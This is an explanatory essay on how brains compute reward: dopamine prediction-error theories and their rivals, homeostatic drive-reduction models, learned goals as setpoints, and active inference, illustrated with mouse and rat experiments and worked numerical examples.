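Suppose a bell rings ten times an hour and food arrives once an hour, always just after a bell. A bell comes before the food 100 percent of the time, and food is a tenth as common as bells, so the chance that a given bell leads to food is 1 × 1/10, or 10 percent. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning. The theory reproduces many classic results, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where the two accounts make different predictions.

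In their simplest experiment, Jeong and colleagues gave inexperienced mice drops of sucrose at random times, 12 seconds apart on average, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens with a fluorescent sensor. According to the TD account, the response should be largest at the start and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sucrose in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. They argue that no prediction error can be larger than the error for a wholly unpredicted reward. One could reply that the mice were still discovering how good sucrose was, so the reward signal itself was growing. But Jeong and colleagues point out that the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. The licking is good evidence that the mice wanted the sucrose, but only indirect evidence about the size of the reward signal in the brain.

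Further tests used a tone that preceded sucrose by three seconds. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation, although the two should develop together if the prediction error drives the prediction and the prediction drives the licking. Lengthening the delay to nine seconds changed the licking but had no significant effect on the dopamine response, even though discounting should have reduced it. When the sucrose stopped, the response to the tone outlasted the licking. A TD learner would have reduced the tone's value to zero, but an animal that learns only when rewards arrive would not revise its memory of what came before them.

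Some of these tests bear more on particular versions of the TD account than on the prediction error itself. In one, a second tone sometimes sounded while the mouse was still waiting for the sucrose signaled by the first. Jeong and colleagues took TD to predict a negative error, because the second tone would restart the model's timing of the reward and so seem to postpone it. They found a small positive response. A TD learner that could keep track of two pending rewards would not treat the first as postponed, but someone would still need to explain how the animal keeps track of both.

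### What happens between trials

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* with an experiment designed to separate the theories. They taught 30 mice that an odour, A, led to water 75 percent of the time. Some mice continued this training. For others, the researchers added water without warning on trials that had previously been blank. Another group received the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

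Water followed odour A as often as before in all three groups. A common measure of contingency is the probability of water with the odour minus the probability without it. For A, this fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups that received extra water. But only the mice that received the extra water without warning licked less in response to A. Their dopamine response to A also fell, and by more than in the mice that were warned.

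The TD formula can account for this because the error at odour A is the value after it minus the value just before it. If these values are 0.7 and 0.1, the error is 0.6. Suppose free water during the waiting period raises the value before the odour to 0.4. The error then drops to 0.3, even though the odour still predicts the same amount of water. When odour C signals the extra water, that water never directly follows the waiting period, so the animal discounts it and the value before odour A rises less.

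This explanation works only if the waiting period counts as a state with a value. A TD model with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, and a model that could time the whole interval perfectly predicted the same fall in both. The model that fitted best had an early and a late waiting state, and it assigned a growing probability to the animal being in the late one, with the next trial near. Because Qian and colleagues had designed those states by hand, which might seem like tailoring the theory to the data, they also trained small neural networks only on the sequence of odours and rewards, using the TD error as the teaching signal. The networks developed similar states on their own.

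The retrospective model depends on how often A precedes water, which was the same in both groups with extra water, so it wrongly predicted similar dopamine responses in both. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 parameter combinations, and none reproduced the observed pattern. A commentary in the same journal issue, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), presents the findings as reaffirming the TD account against recent challenges.

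In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) reconcile the retrospective model with Qian and colleagues' results by suggesting that mice partly group together odours that precede the same reward. When odour C signals the extra water, some odour has still come before every drop, and this preserves the response to odour A. The assumption was added after the fact, but the mice in the original experiment did learn about odour C unusually fast, as they would if they were treating it as another version of A.

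In another experiment in the same paper, mice learned that each of two tones led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard tone A without sucrose until they stopped responding to it. A second group had the same unrewarded A trials mixed with rewarded trials of tone B. Later, after both tones had gone unrewarded for a while, sucrose again followed each tone half the time. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second group relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 percent of them never did. On the retrospective theory, each drop of sucrose without a preceding A weakened the memory that A comes before sucrose.

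Some prediction-error models can explain that result by assuming that the mice sort their experience into hidden contexts, and that the old memory survives only if the mice decide they are in a new one. Jeong and colleagues therefore separated the stages, giving mice five days of A without sucrose, which should have protected the old memory, and then several days of B with sucrose. These mice were also slow to relearn A. In another group, the memory of A was preserved by suppressing dopamine neurons as the sucrose arrived after B. The neural network that Qian and colleagues had used successfully could not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

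Neither side's model explains all of this without further assumptions. The TD account depends on having the right states for an apparently empty interval, and the retrospective account depends on the mice treating two odours as nearly the same. Much of the disagreement about dopamine is about how an animal divides up its situation, the part of an agent's values that Aronowitz thought reward and expected value leave out.

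### Ten times fewer lessons

In most TD models, the learning rate α is a free parameter that researchers fit to the data. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that in mice it increases roughly in proportion to the time between rewards. With about a minute between trials, mice needed an average of 94 pairings of a tone with sucrose before they began to lick in anticipation. With ten minutes between trials, they needed 8.8. Both groups learned after about an hour and a half of training, so about nine in ten of the pairings in the first group apparently added no learning. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, emerging after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

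Control experiments tested several other explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly, so having fewer trials a day did not explain why other mice learned quickly. Keeping mice on this schedule in the apparatus for 55 minutes after their last trial did not speed up their learning. Playing irrelevant tones during the ten-minute gaps did not impair learning.

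The number of rewards mice needed to learn depended on the time between rewards, not between tones. When only half the tones led to sucrose, mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as usual, so they had heard about as many tones as mice that got sucrose every time. The rule was inaccurate when trials were an hour apart, predicting that mice would learn in 1.3 trials when they took 3.6.

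The retrospective model implies this rule because it learns only when a reward arrives. If rewards are rare, each one has to produce more learning. Otherwise, the animal's memory of what precedes rewards would cover a much longer period than its estimate of how common they are. The TD formula is compatible with this rule, since α can be any number, but does not predict it. When Burke and colleagues scaled the learning rate by hand in a TD model, the model roughly fit the licking but did not reproduce the size of the dopamine responses.

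They also found a problem that adjusting α cannot solve. In the worked example, a single rewarded trial gives the tone a value of 0.5. After that, the tone produces an error of 0.5 and a missing drop of water produces an error of −0.5. The burst at the tone and the dip at the missing water should therefore grow together, and if the error moves back gradually through the delay, the dip should appear first. In mice that got sucrose on half the trials, dopamine responses to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but dips at the missing sucrose emerged only after about 107. Dips are harder to see than bursts because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. That might make the dips smaller, but it does not obviously explain why they started so late. A TD model in which animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn when it will come might explain the late dips, but the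 error in that model would no longer move back gradually.

In 2013, researchers found another anomaly. Dopamine in the striatum climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, even though a fully predicted reward should produce no errors on the way. But if the animal's estimates rise ever more steeply as it gets closer, say from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8, each step produces a larger error than the last, and the growing errors look like a ramp. Ordinary learning would tend to even out such estimates, so something has to keep them steep. Other researchers take the ramps as a sign that dopamine also carries value or motivation directly. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that the spacing of trials matters here too. In mice, the ramps appear only when the gap between trials is short compared with the trial itself, and any of these explanations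 will have to account for that.

### Errors without reward

The TD account could be right that dopamine reflects a subtraction but wrong about which quantities are subtracted. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine while rats heard two pairs of sounds, A then B and C then D, with nothing following either pair. Every sound produced a burst of dopamine at first, and all the bursts shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine responded to novelty. But the bursts for B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further.

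When the researchers reversed the order in another group, so that B came before A, the response to B returned at once. In a third group they swapped the pairs, playing D after A and B after C. Each sound was still familiar and still followed another sound, but the responses rose again, this time over a few seconds. The rats had evidently learned which particular sound to expect. The same parts of the striatum later showed ordinary reward prediction errors when the rats learned that B led to food.

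Dopamine responses to the unpredictable sounds shrank. Costa and colleagues argue that this counts against one defense of the reward account, that sounds have a little value of their own because they might be informative or because the rats had come to associate sounds in general with food. If so, the responses should have grown, as responses to food cues do. In the final test, rats looked for food more often after A, which had once preceded B, than after C, but their dopamine responses to the two sounds were much the same. If dopamine carries a general prediction error, it is not obvious why this inference showed in the rats' behavior but not in the dopamine signal.

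Another kind of error concerns the animal's own actions. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear end, rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording. It hardly responded to rewards, and did not change significantly when they were larger or smaller than expected.

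The signal resembled an action prediction error, which is the action taken minus the degree to which the situation predicted it. If a mouse goes left on 80 percent of low tones, going left once more produces an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Consistent with this, the dopamine response shrank as the mice learned the task, even after accounting for changes in their movements. It grew again when white noise replaced the familiar tones and the mice made the same movement. Stimulating dopamine release in this region as a mouse chose a side made it more likely to choose that side again after the same sound. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum did not have this effect.

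A learner with only this signal would repeat whatever it happened to do, good or bad. Greenstreet and colleagues' model therefore pairs it with reward prediction errors. The reward errors identify the successful actions, and the action errors turn those actions into stable habits. A similar process may have contributed to the long runs of one choice in the two-spout experiment, although a slowly formed habit would not explain why those mice switched so abruptly. An animal can come to favour an action without assigning it a value, so we cannot read its values directly from its choices.

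Even in the regions where the reward prediction error fits best, it may be only one part of what dopamine signals. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a new theory that will either considerably improve the TD account or replace it.

### Where the reward comes from

Even if the TD account is entirely correct, it does not explain why anything is rewarding. In the worked example, the reward signal of 1 for the drop of water was an assumption. If an electric shock had been given the same signal, the formula would have worked the same way, and the agent would have learned to value the tone that announced the shock. The error can spread value from the water to the tone, and from the tone to whatever predicts the tone, but it needs some reward as an input to start from.

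The rival accounts do not explain where value comes from either. The retrospective model of Jeong and colleagues treats some stimuli as innately meaningful and scales the dopamine response to sucrose by an incentive value that it does not derive. Because the errors that Costa and colleagues observed need no reward, they do not rank anything. A rat that perfectly predicts B after A has no reason yet to prefer B to D. Action prediction errors strengthen whatever the animal already does.

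This gap also makes the theories harder to test, because researchers can measure dopamine but have to assume the size of the reward signal. When the dopamine response to sucrose grows over the first session, either the formula is wrong or the sucrose is becoming more rewarding, and researchers can't tell which from the recording alone.

Thirst makes a few microlitres of liquid worth learning about, but the TD formula has no term for it, so a modeller must supply a rule that converts the degree of thirst into an amount of reward. In practice, experimenters make the animals thirsty before the first trial. Burke and colleagues restricted their mice's water until the mice weighed 85 to 90 percent of their normal weight, and kept them at that weight throughout. Qian and colleagues had to check that mice receiving twice as much water were not simply less thirsty.

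## Reward computed from the body's needs

An older tradition in psychology derives reward from bodily needs such as thirst. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed that things are rewarding because they reduce a drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) summarizes his theory, in which a need is a departure of the body's internal state from its best level and a drive is the process that turns the need into motivation. Water would then be rewarding to a thirsty mouse because it brings the mouse's fluids closer to their best level.

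Drive reduction was the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but psychologists kept finding rewards that did not fit it. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley to drink milk, but not to get milk delivered straight into the stomach. Hungry animals will drink saccharin solution, which has no calories. Animals also eat and drink before their bodies have any detectable shortage, and people work for money, which does not itself relieve a bodily need.

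### The drive formula

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea into a reward function that a learning agent can use. They describe the body's state H as a list of levels, such as blood sugar, temperature and hydration. Each level hᵢ has a setpoint hᵢ*, and drive is a kind of distance between the levels and their setpoints:

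D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

In words, take how far each variable is from its setpoint, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the mth root. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose satiety and hydration each have a setpoint of 10, and n and m are both 2, so that drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the setpoints. A mouse with a satiety of 9 and a hydration of 4 has a drive of √(1² + 6²), or about 6.08. One unit of water lowers this to about 5.10, a reward of 0.98. One unit of food lowers it only to 6, a reward of 0.08. Swapping the satiety and hydration levels would swap the two rewards, and a mouse at both setpoints should refuse both food and water.

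| Satiety | Hydration | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10 | −1 | −1 |

With Euclidean distance, a mouse that lacks only water gets a reward of exactly 1 for each unit it drinks until it reaches the setpoint, however thirsty it is. To avoid this, Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. A mouse 6 units short of water then gets a reward of 36 − 25 = 11 for the first unit and only 1 for the last.

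Making m larger than 1 causes needs to compete. With the same n and m, a mouse 2 units short of food earns 3 from a unit of food if it has no other needs, but only 0.79 if it is also 3 units short of water. This matches experiments in which thirst suppresses responses for food and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. (Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, an earlier conference paper, print the condition as m > n > 2. That must be a slip, since food would then be worth most to an animal that hardly needed it.)

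The condition also makes the animal averse to risk. For the mouse 6 units short of water, one unit for certain earns a reward of 11, while a coin toss for two units or nothing earns 10 on average. This is realistic up to a point, but Juechems and Summerfield note that birds make risky foraging choices at dusk, when they need enough energy to survive a cold night. A bird that is 4 units short and will die before morning unless it gets all 4 should prefer a coin toss for 4 units or nothing to a certain 2. Yet the formula gives the certain 2 a reward of 12 and the toss an average of 8, because its smooth measure of distance leaves out the point at which the animal dies.

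### Estimating what a drink will do

The formula alone does not explain why milk put directly into the stomach is a poor reward. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates K, a meal's effect on the body, from taste and smell before the true effect is known. It calculates the reward from that estimate, while the body's state changes by the true amount. Milk that bypasses the mouth has an estimated effect of zero. Saccharin tastes as if it contained calories, so the animal overestimates its effect.

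An experiment from 1969 supports the separation. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of another. Only the group that received water by mouth took to the yellow key. In related tests, animals stopped responding after the same amount of water by either route. Taste therefore determined whether the animals would work for water, while the water's effect on the body determined when they stopped.

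This rescues the theory, but it makes reward an estimated fall in drive, and a modeller who can freely choose the estimate can explain almost any preference. To prevent this, the estimates would have to track what food and drink do to the body. There is some evidence that they do, since Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

To model overeating of very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin also add a bonus T to the reward that doesn't depend on need. If drive is the square of the shortfall, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the amount eaten each time. An agent that gets a bonus of 4 for each one-unit snack will therefore keep eating until it is 2 units over the original setpoint. This fits the facts about binge eating reasonably well, but it means that some reward is not drive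 reduction. Juechems and Summerfield concede the same about an extra bite of dessert on a full stomach.

### Why relief adds up to stability

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that seeks as much relief as possible does not benefit from making itself thirsty in order to enjoy drinking, provided that it discounts later rewards.

Write Dₜ for the drive at time t, so that the reward for each step is Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. The discounted sum of rewards is

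(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

This holds for any path that ends at the setpoint, where drive is zero, and for an endless path if drive stays bounded. Because the initial drive D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the policy that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of later drives lowest.

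Suppose an animal starts with a drive of 6. On one route its drive falls to 3 and then to 0. On another it rises to 9 before falling to 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the direct route earns a total reward of 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, and the detour earns −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1. Without discounting (γ = 1), both routes earn 6, because the intermediate drives cancel and only the first and last count. An animal could then come close to dying of thirst on the way without reducing its total reward.

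Keramati and Gutkin take this as an explanation of why animals discount the future, but discounting is necessary only because they define reward as a change in drive. An agent that minimized its total drive, without discounting, would still prefer the direct route, with a total of 3 against 9.

Yoshida and colleagues point out a link to reward shaping, a technique in which a designer adds rewards for progress in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. The homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

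Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

The part in the first brackets is a shaping reward of this kind. The rest is a small penalty for being out of balance. So an agent rewarded for relief and an agent penalized for need have the same best policy, and once both have learned it, you can't tell from their choices which of the two quantities their brains compute.

The same long-run sum explains some behaviour that moves the body away from its setpoint. In an experiment published in 1980, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. The drop gradually disappeared by the eighth day. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Hull's theory could not explain why an animal would create a deviation when it has no need. Keramati and Gutkin's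 simulated agent also learned to warm up early, because a little early warming prevents a larger drop later.

### When values change at once

If reward depends on need, it should change as soon as the need does. The evidence from rats is mixed. Juechems and Summerfield cite Mollenauer's experiment, in which well-fed rats immediately ran more slowly for food, as showing an effect that does not depend on training. But the title of Mollenauer's paper includes the phrase "different effects depending on the amount of preshift training". In *Extinction of an instrumental running response in rats*, when all the rats were full, those that had learned to run while hungry still ran faster than the others at first, and slowed down only over further trials. In *Effect of shifts in body weight on rats' straight alley performance*, Capaldi found that the size of the reward also mattered. After long training,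 rats whose hunger she reduced slowed to the speed of rats that had never been hungrier, or below it if the reward was large.

Lever pressing seems to adjust even more slowly. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. When Balleine fed some of them until they were full and tested them with no food available, they pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after pressing produced food again and they ate it while full.

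Salt allows a cleaner test because laboratory animals get plenty of sodium in their diet, so an experimenter can create a need that the animal has never had. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that a metal lever signalled a squirt of solution as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats' sodium. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although that much salt had always disgusted them.

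This result is hard to explain if the rat looks up a stored value. Suppose the lever has a value of −1 after training. In the TD formula, that value changes only when there is a new prediction error, and there had been none. Storing a separate value for each internal state doesn't help either, because the rat had never seen the lever while short of sodium. The entry for that state would be either blank or a guess based on the rat's bad experiences.

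The drive formula gives the right answer if the lever reminds the rat of the salt itself rather than a stored value for it. The rat then needs to know only what it will receive and its current state. Suppose sodium is the only need, with a setpoint of 10 and n = m, and the rat expects 3 units. If the rat is in balance, the salt would raise its sodium from 10 to 13, a reward of −3. If it is depleted to 5, the same salt would raise its sodium from 5 to 8, a reward of +3.

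*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* offers a rival account, in which the animal's present state adjusts a stored value. Keramati and Gutkin describe this as multiplying the learned value by a factor that reflects the animal's need. That would work well for hunger, but multiplying a learned value of −1 by a positive factor cannot make it positive, so for salt the adjustment must do more than scale the value.

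*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, instead of a single overall value, and combines them using weights that depend on current needs. A rat might have stored a prediction of "3 units of salt" for the lever, and the weight on salt could change from −1 to +1 overnight. A commenter on the post prefers the explanation that the rat imagines the salt and how it would feel. The author replies that the experiment is consistent with both explanations, which seems right.

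None of this explains why Balleine's rats kept pressing. Keramati and Gutkin suggest in their conference paper that learning systems differ in how they take need into account. Reactions to a cue, such as approaching it, depend directly on an estimate of what the outcome would do for the body now. Deliberate actions depend on the remembered value of the outcome, which the animal has to update by trying the outcome in its new state. Habits are no longer linked to a specific outcome, so they cannot adjust to a particular need. This division fits both experiments, but it means the drive formula describes only some of an animal's choices at any given moment.

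### Dopamine and the taste of salt

Dopamine responses to salt reverse along with the behaviour. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted a salty solution, their dopamine neuron activity fell below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those for sucrose.

Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, studied how salt loses its appeal as a sodium deficit is corrected. They infused salt solution into the mouths of sodium-depleted rats while measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. The rats stayed keen throughout the session with a weak solution, but with a strong one both their eager behaviour and their dopamine responses faded. In the rats that reached satiation, both changes were sharp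 and came only after the rats had received enough sodium to replace what depletion typically removes. Dopamine dropped just before the behaviour changed.

A setpoint theory predicts the timing of the change in response, but has trouble explaining its sharpness. If n is larger than m, each infusion should be slightly less rewarding than the one before, so the response should taper off. A drive that rose linearly with the shortfall would produce a steady response and then a sudden switch, but greater need would then no longer make a given amount of salt more rewarding. The rats' own sense of their sodium level may also change abruptly, in which case the data would fit either shape of drive. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* shows that a learning model with a drive function can reproduce how taste and need interact,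 but other rules that made salt more rewarding when sodium was low might do so as well.

### Goals as setpoints

Most of what people want does not correspond to any obvious quantity in the blood. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn setpoints for things like financial security, professional status and moral worth, and that progress towards them is rewarding in the same way as a drink when one is thirsty. On this account, a student could decide to become a lawyer and then value whatever brought her closer to that goal, such as studying for exams, without having to compare the total reward of every possible career.

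Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even when customers were plentiful. A driver who wanted to maximize income per hour would work longer when customers were plentiful. Money in general fits this pattern less well because, as Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge, getting richer does not always reduce the desire for more.

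In their own experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Participants tended to correct imbalances, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance. But because the payment rule rewarded balance, someone who cared only about money would also have had good reason to balance the zoo. The choices are therefore weak evidence on whether people have setpoints of their own.

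Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, separated goals from payoffs more successfully. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. The middle symbol often appeared with only the 14-point symbol in the first set, where it was the better choice, and with only the 86-point symbol in the second, where it was the worse one. When the researchers later mixed the two sets, participants chose the first middle symbol on 57 percent of the trials that included it and the second on 36 percent. They also rated the first as worth more, about 56 points against 39. A replication gave the same results.

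Molinaro and Collins explain this by adding a reward for reaching a goal:

reward = ω × (goal reached) + (1 − ω) × (points)

Here "goal reached" is 1 if the person picked the best option available and 0 otherwise, and ω (omega) sets how much that matters. If ω is 0.5 and 50 points count as 0.5, the middle symbol earns 0.75 when it is the best choice and 0.25 when it is not. A rival theory, that people rescale each outcome to the range of its set, predicts no difference, because both sets had the same range. (In one older data set of 60 people, the rival did slightly better.)

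This is good evidence that people generate some of their own reward. It's weaker evidence for setpoints, because the model's goal signal is all or nothing. Getting 50 points when 86 were available earns no more credit for the goal than getting 14, whereas a theory based on distance from a setpoint would give partial credit.

### Where the setpoints come from

A setpoint can explain why water is rewarding, but the setpoint itself needs an explanation. For hydration and temperature, the usual one is evolution. Hamidi and Deacon object that this only postpones the question. Even if they are right, an animal that inherits a single setpoint doesn't need to inherit a separate reward for every drink in every bodily condition. The setpoint also covers conditions the animal has never been in, as with the salt-depleted rats.

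Some physiologists doubt that there is a setpoint to inherit. They think a variable such as body weight settles where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always describe such a system with a drive function whose minimum is at the settling point. But then the setpoint is a summary of how the body behaves, and no circuit has to compare anything with it. For the brain to compute the value of water in the sense that matters here, something in it has to carry information about the shortfall, even if nothing represents the setpoint itself.

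The objection is much stronger for learned goals. If people choose goals because they are rewarding, and things are rewarding because they bring goals closer, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit this. They suggest that simple needs may give rise to more complex goals as means to an end, and that friends and advertising supply others, but say they do not know how people set goals.

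Rigoli tries to fill the gap by appealing to learning. In one experiment he describes, rats saw a cue before receiving sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, even though they should no longer have wanted the sugar water it had predicted. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself. The rats may instead have been using a stored value that nothing had yet corrected, as a TD learner would. Even if Rigoli is right, the result explains how an animal comes to want something new but doesn't explain why it would ever have enough of it.

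### Is this just ordinary reinforcement learning?

One could also object that the theory adds nothing new, since a standard algorithm could handle the learning if the state included hunger and thirst alongside the odours and spouts, and the reward depended on all of them. Keramati and Gutkin agree that this works in principle. In their conference paper, they propose this combined state but warn that it has so many combinations that learning becomes nearly impossible in practice. Ten bodily variables with ten levels each already give ten billion internal states.

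So the objection is right that homeostatic reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning with a particular reward function. It avoids the reward paradox only in the sense that it specifies the function. But specifying it is a real claim, because most reward functions do not fit the drive formula. For example, the best reward function in the foraging simulations by Singh, Lewis and Barto gave an agent that had just eaten a higher reward for being thirsty than for not being thirsty, which no measure of distance from a setpoint of "neither hungry nor thirsty" could do.

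The formula also leads to different predictions from simpler rules. Many earlier models multiply the size of a reward by the animal's need, so more is always better. Under the drive formula, a mouse that is 1 unit short of water and has no other needs gets a reward of 1 for drinking one unit, 0 for drinking two and −1 for drinking three. Mixtures should also beat larger amounts of one thing. In the Euclidean example, a mouse at 4 on both scales gets a reward of 1.41 from a unit each of food and water but only 1.27 from two units of food. Juechems and Summerfield cite an old finding that fits this prediction, in which animals valued a cue associated with both food and water more than a cue associated with only one of them.

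Keramati and Gutkin suggest a test in which, for an hour, each press of a lever delivers 1 gram of food, and then the amount suddenly drops to an eighth of a gram. In older models of bodily regulation, an animal acts whenever it falls below its setpoint, so it should switch directly from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a faster one. An animal trying to stay as close as possible to its setpoint should first wait as long as usual, find that the meal is too small, and press in a quick burst to make up the difference before settling down.

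The two-spout experiment by Richman and colleagues gives the drive formula less support. When a mouse's needs are balanced, one drink makes food the more rewarding option, so a mouse that always took the larger reward would alternate between food and water. The mice in the experiment didn't do this. The formula could still correctly describe how rewarding each drink was to them, but something else determined when they switched.

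## Value as evidence for the agent's own model

Drive theories need both a setpoint and a rule that makes moving towards the setpoint rewarding. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, replaces both with a prediction and has no separate reward signal. On this account, a mouse's brain predicts that its body will be well hydrated. Thirst is a sign that the prediction is failing, and drinking makes it come true.

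### Value as a log probability

An agent in this theory has a generative model, a set of probabilities for what it will observe and for the hidden causes of those observations. Some of these are prior beliefs, which the agent has before it observes anything in particular. ("Belief" here means only a probability that the system represents in some way. The mouse need not be aware of it.) The probability of an observation o under a model m is the model evidence, P(o | m). Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, answer their own question by defining value as the logarithm of the evidence:

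V(o) = ln P(o | m)

The negative of this quantity is called surprise. Suppose a mouse's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being hydrated and 0.1 to being dehydrated. The natural logarithms are about −0.1 and −2.3, so being hydrated is worth about 2.2 nats more. This difference depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, so 0.09 and 0.01 would give the same result.

If the model spreads its probability over all levels of hydration in a bell curve centred on 10, the log probability falls with the square of the distance from 10, just like the squared-shortfall drive with its sign reversed. The setpoint is the centre of the curve, and a narrower curve makes the same shortfall matter more.

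Working out the evidence exactly is usually impractical, because the agent would have to add up every hidden cause that might have produced what it observes. It therefore minimizes a quantity that can never be smaller than the surprise, the variational free energy:

F = surprise + error in beliefs about hidden causes

The error is the distance, in nats, between the agent's current beliefs and those given by Bayes' rule. Suppose a mouse thinks a spout is equally likely to be full or empty, and then hears a drip, which has a probability of 0.8 if the spout is full and 0.2 if it is empty. The overall probability of a drip was 0.5, so the surprise is 0.69. If the mouse ignores the drip and keeps its old beliefs, the error is 0.22 and the free energy is 0.92. Updating to an 80 percent chance that the spout is full removes the error. To reduce the surprise as well, the mouse has to act to get different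 observations.

### Parking a car without a reward

Friston and colleagues object that explanations in terms of value tend to be circular, because they define optimal behaviour as whatever maximizes value and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes. The objection is fair when a researcher infers a reward function from the same behaviour the function is supposed to explain, but not when the reward is fixed beforehand, like the score in a video game.

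They illustrate their alternative with the mountain car, a standard test problem. A car in a valley has to park partway up the right-hand slope, but its engine is too weak to drive straight there. It must first climb the opposite slope and use the momentum from coming back down.

Friston and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and velocities into 1,024 states and let the agent choose among five levels of acceleration, from hard left to hard right. They gave the agent a prior belief that the car would be standing still at the parking place after 16 time steps, but no reward function. The agent worked back from that final state to infer which states and accelerations would lead to it, and revised the whole sequence eight times before each move. It then chose the action most likely to produce the observation it predicted next. The car moved away from the parking place, gathered speed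 on the way back and reached its goal.

The agent already knew how the car would respond to each acceleration, so it had to plan but not learn. A conventional planner with a reward for being parked at the last step could find a similar route. In this example, a belief about the outcome can evidently replace a reward, but there is no evidence that it works better.

Friston and colleagues also argue that prior beliefs can specify behaviour that no value function can. Someone walking laps round a pond cannot always be heading for a more valuable place, because the starting point would have to be more valuable than itself by the end of each lap. But this is a problem only if value depends on place alone and the walker always moves towards higher value. Rewarding each clockwise step, for example, would also produce laps.

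### Expected free energy

To choose between plans, an agent has to consider observations it has not made yet. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, score each plan by its expected free energy, G, which has two parts:

G(plan) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[information gained about hidden causes]

The ln P(o) term is lower when the plan is likely to lead to outcomes that the agent's prior makes highly probable. The information term measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change after seeing the results. A lower total, G, is better, and the agent usually picks a plan at random, with higher probability for plans with lower G.

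Suppose the mouse's priors are 0.9 for getting water and 0.1 for getting none. The left spout is familiar and gives water on half of licks, at random. The right spout is new, and the mouse thinks it is equally likely to give water always or never. At either spout, the chance of water on the next lick is one half.

| Spout | Cost from preferences | Information gained | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (familiar) | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
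| Right (new) | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

One lick at the new spout would show whether it works, and that information is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(−G), the mouse tries the new spout two times out of three.

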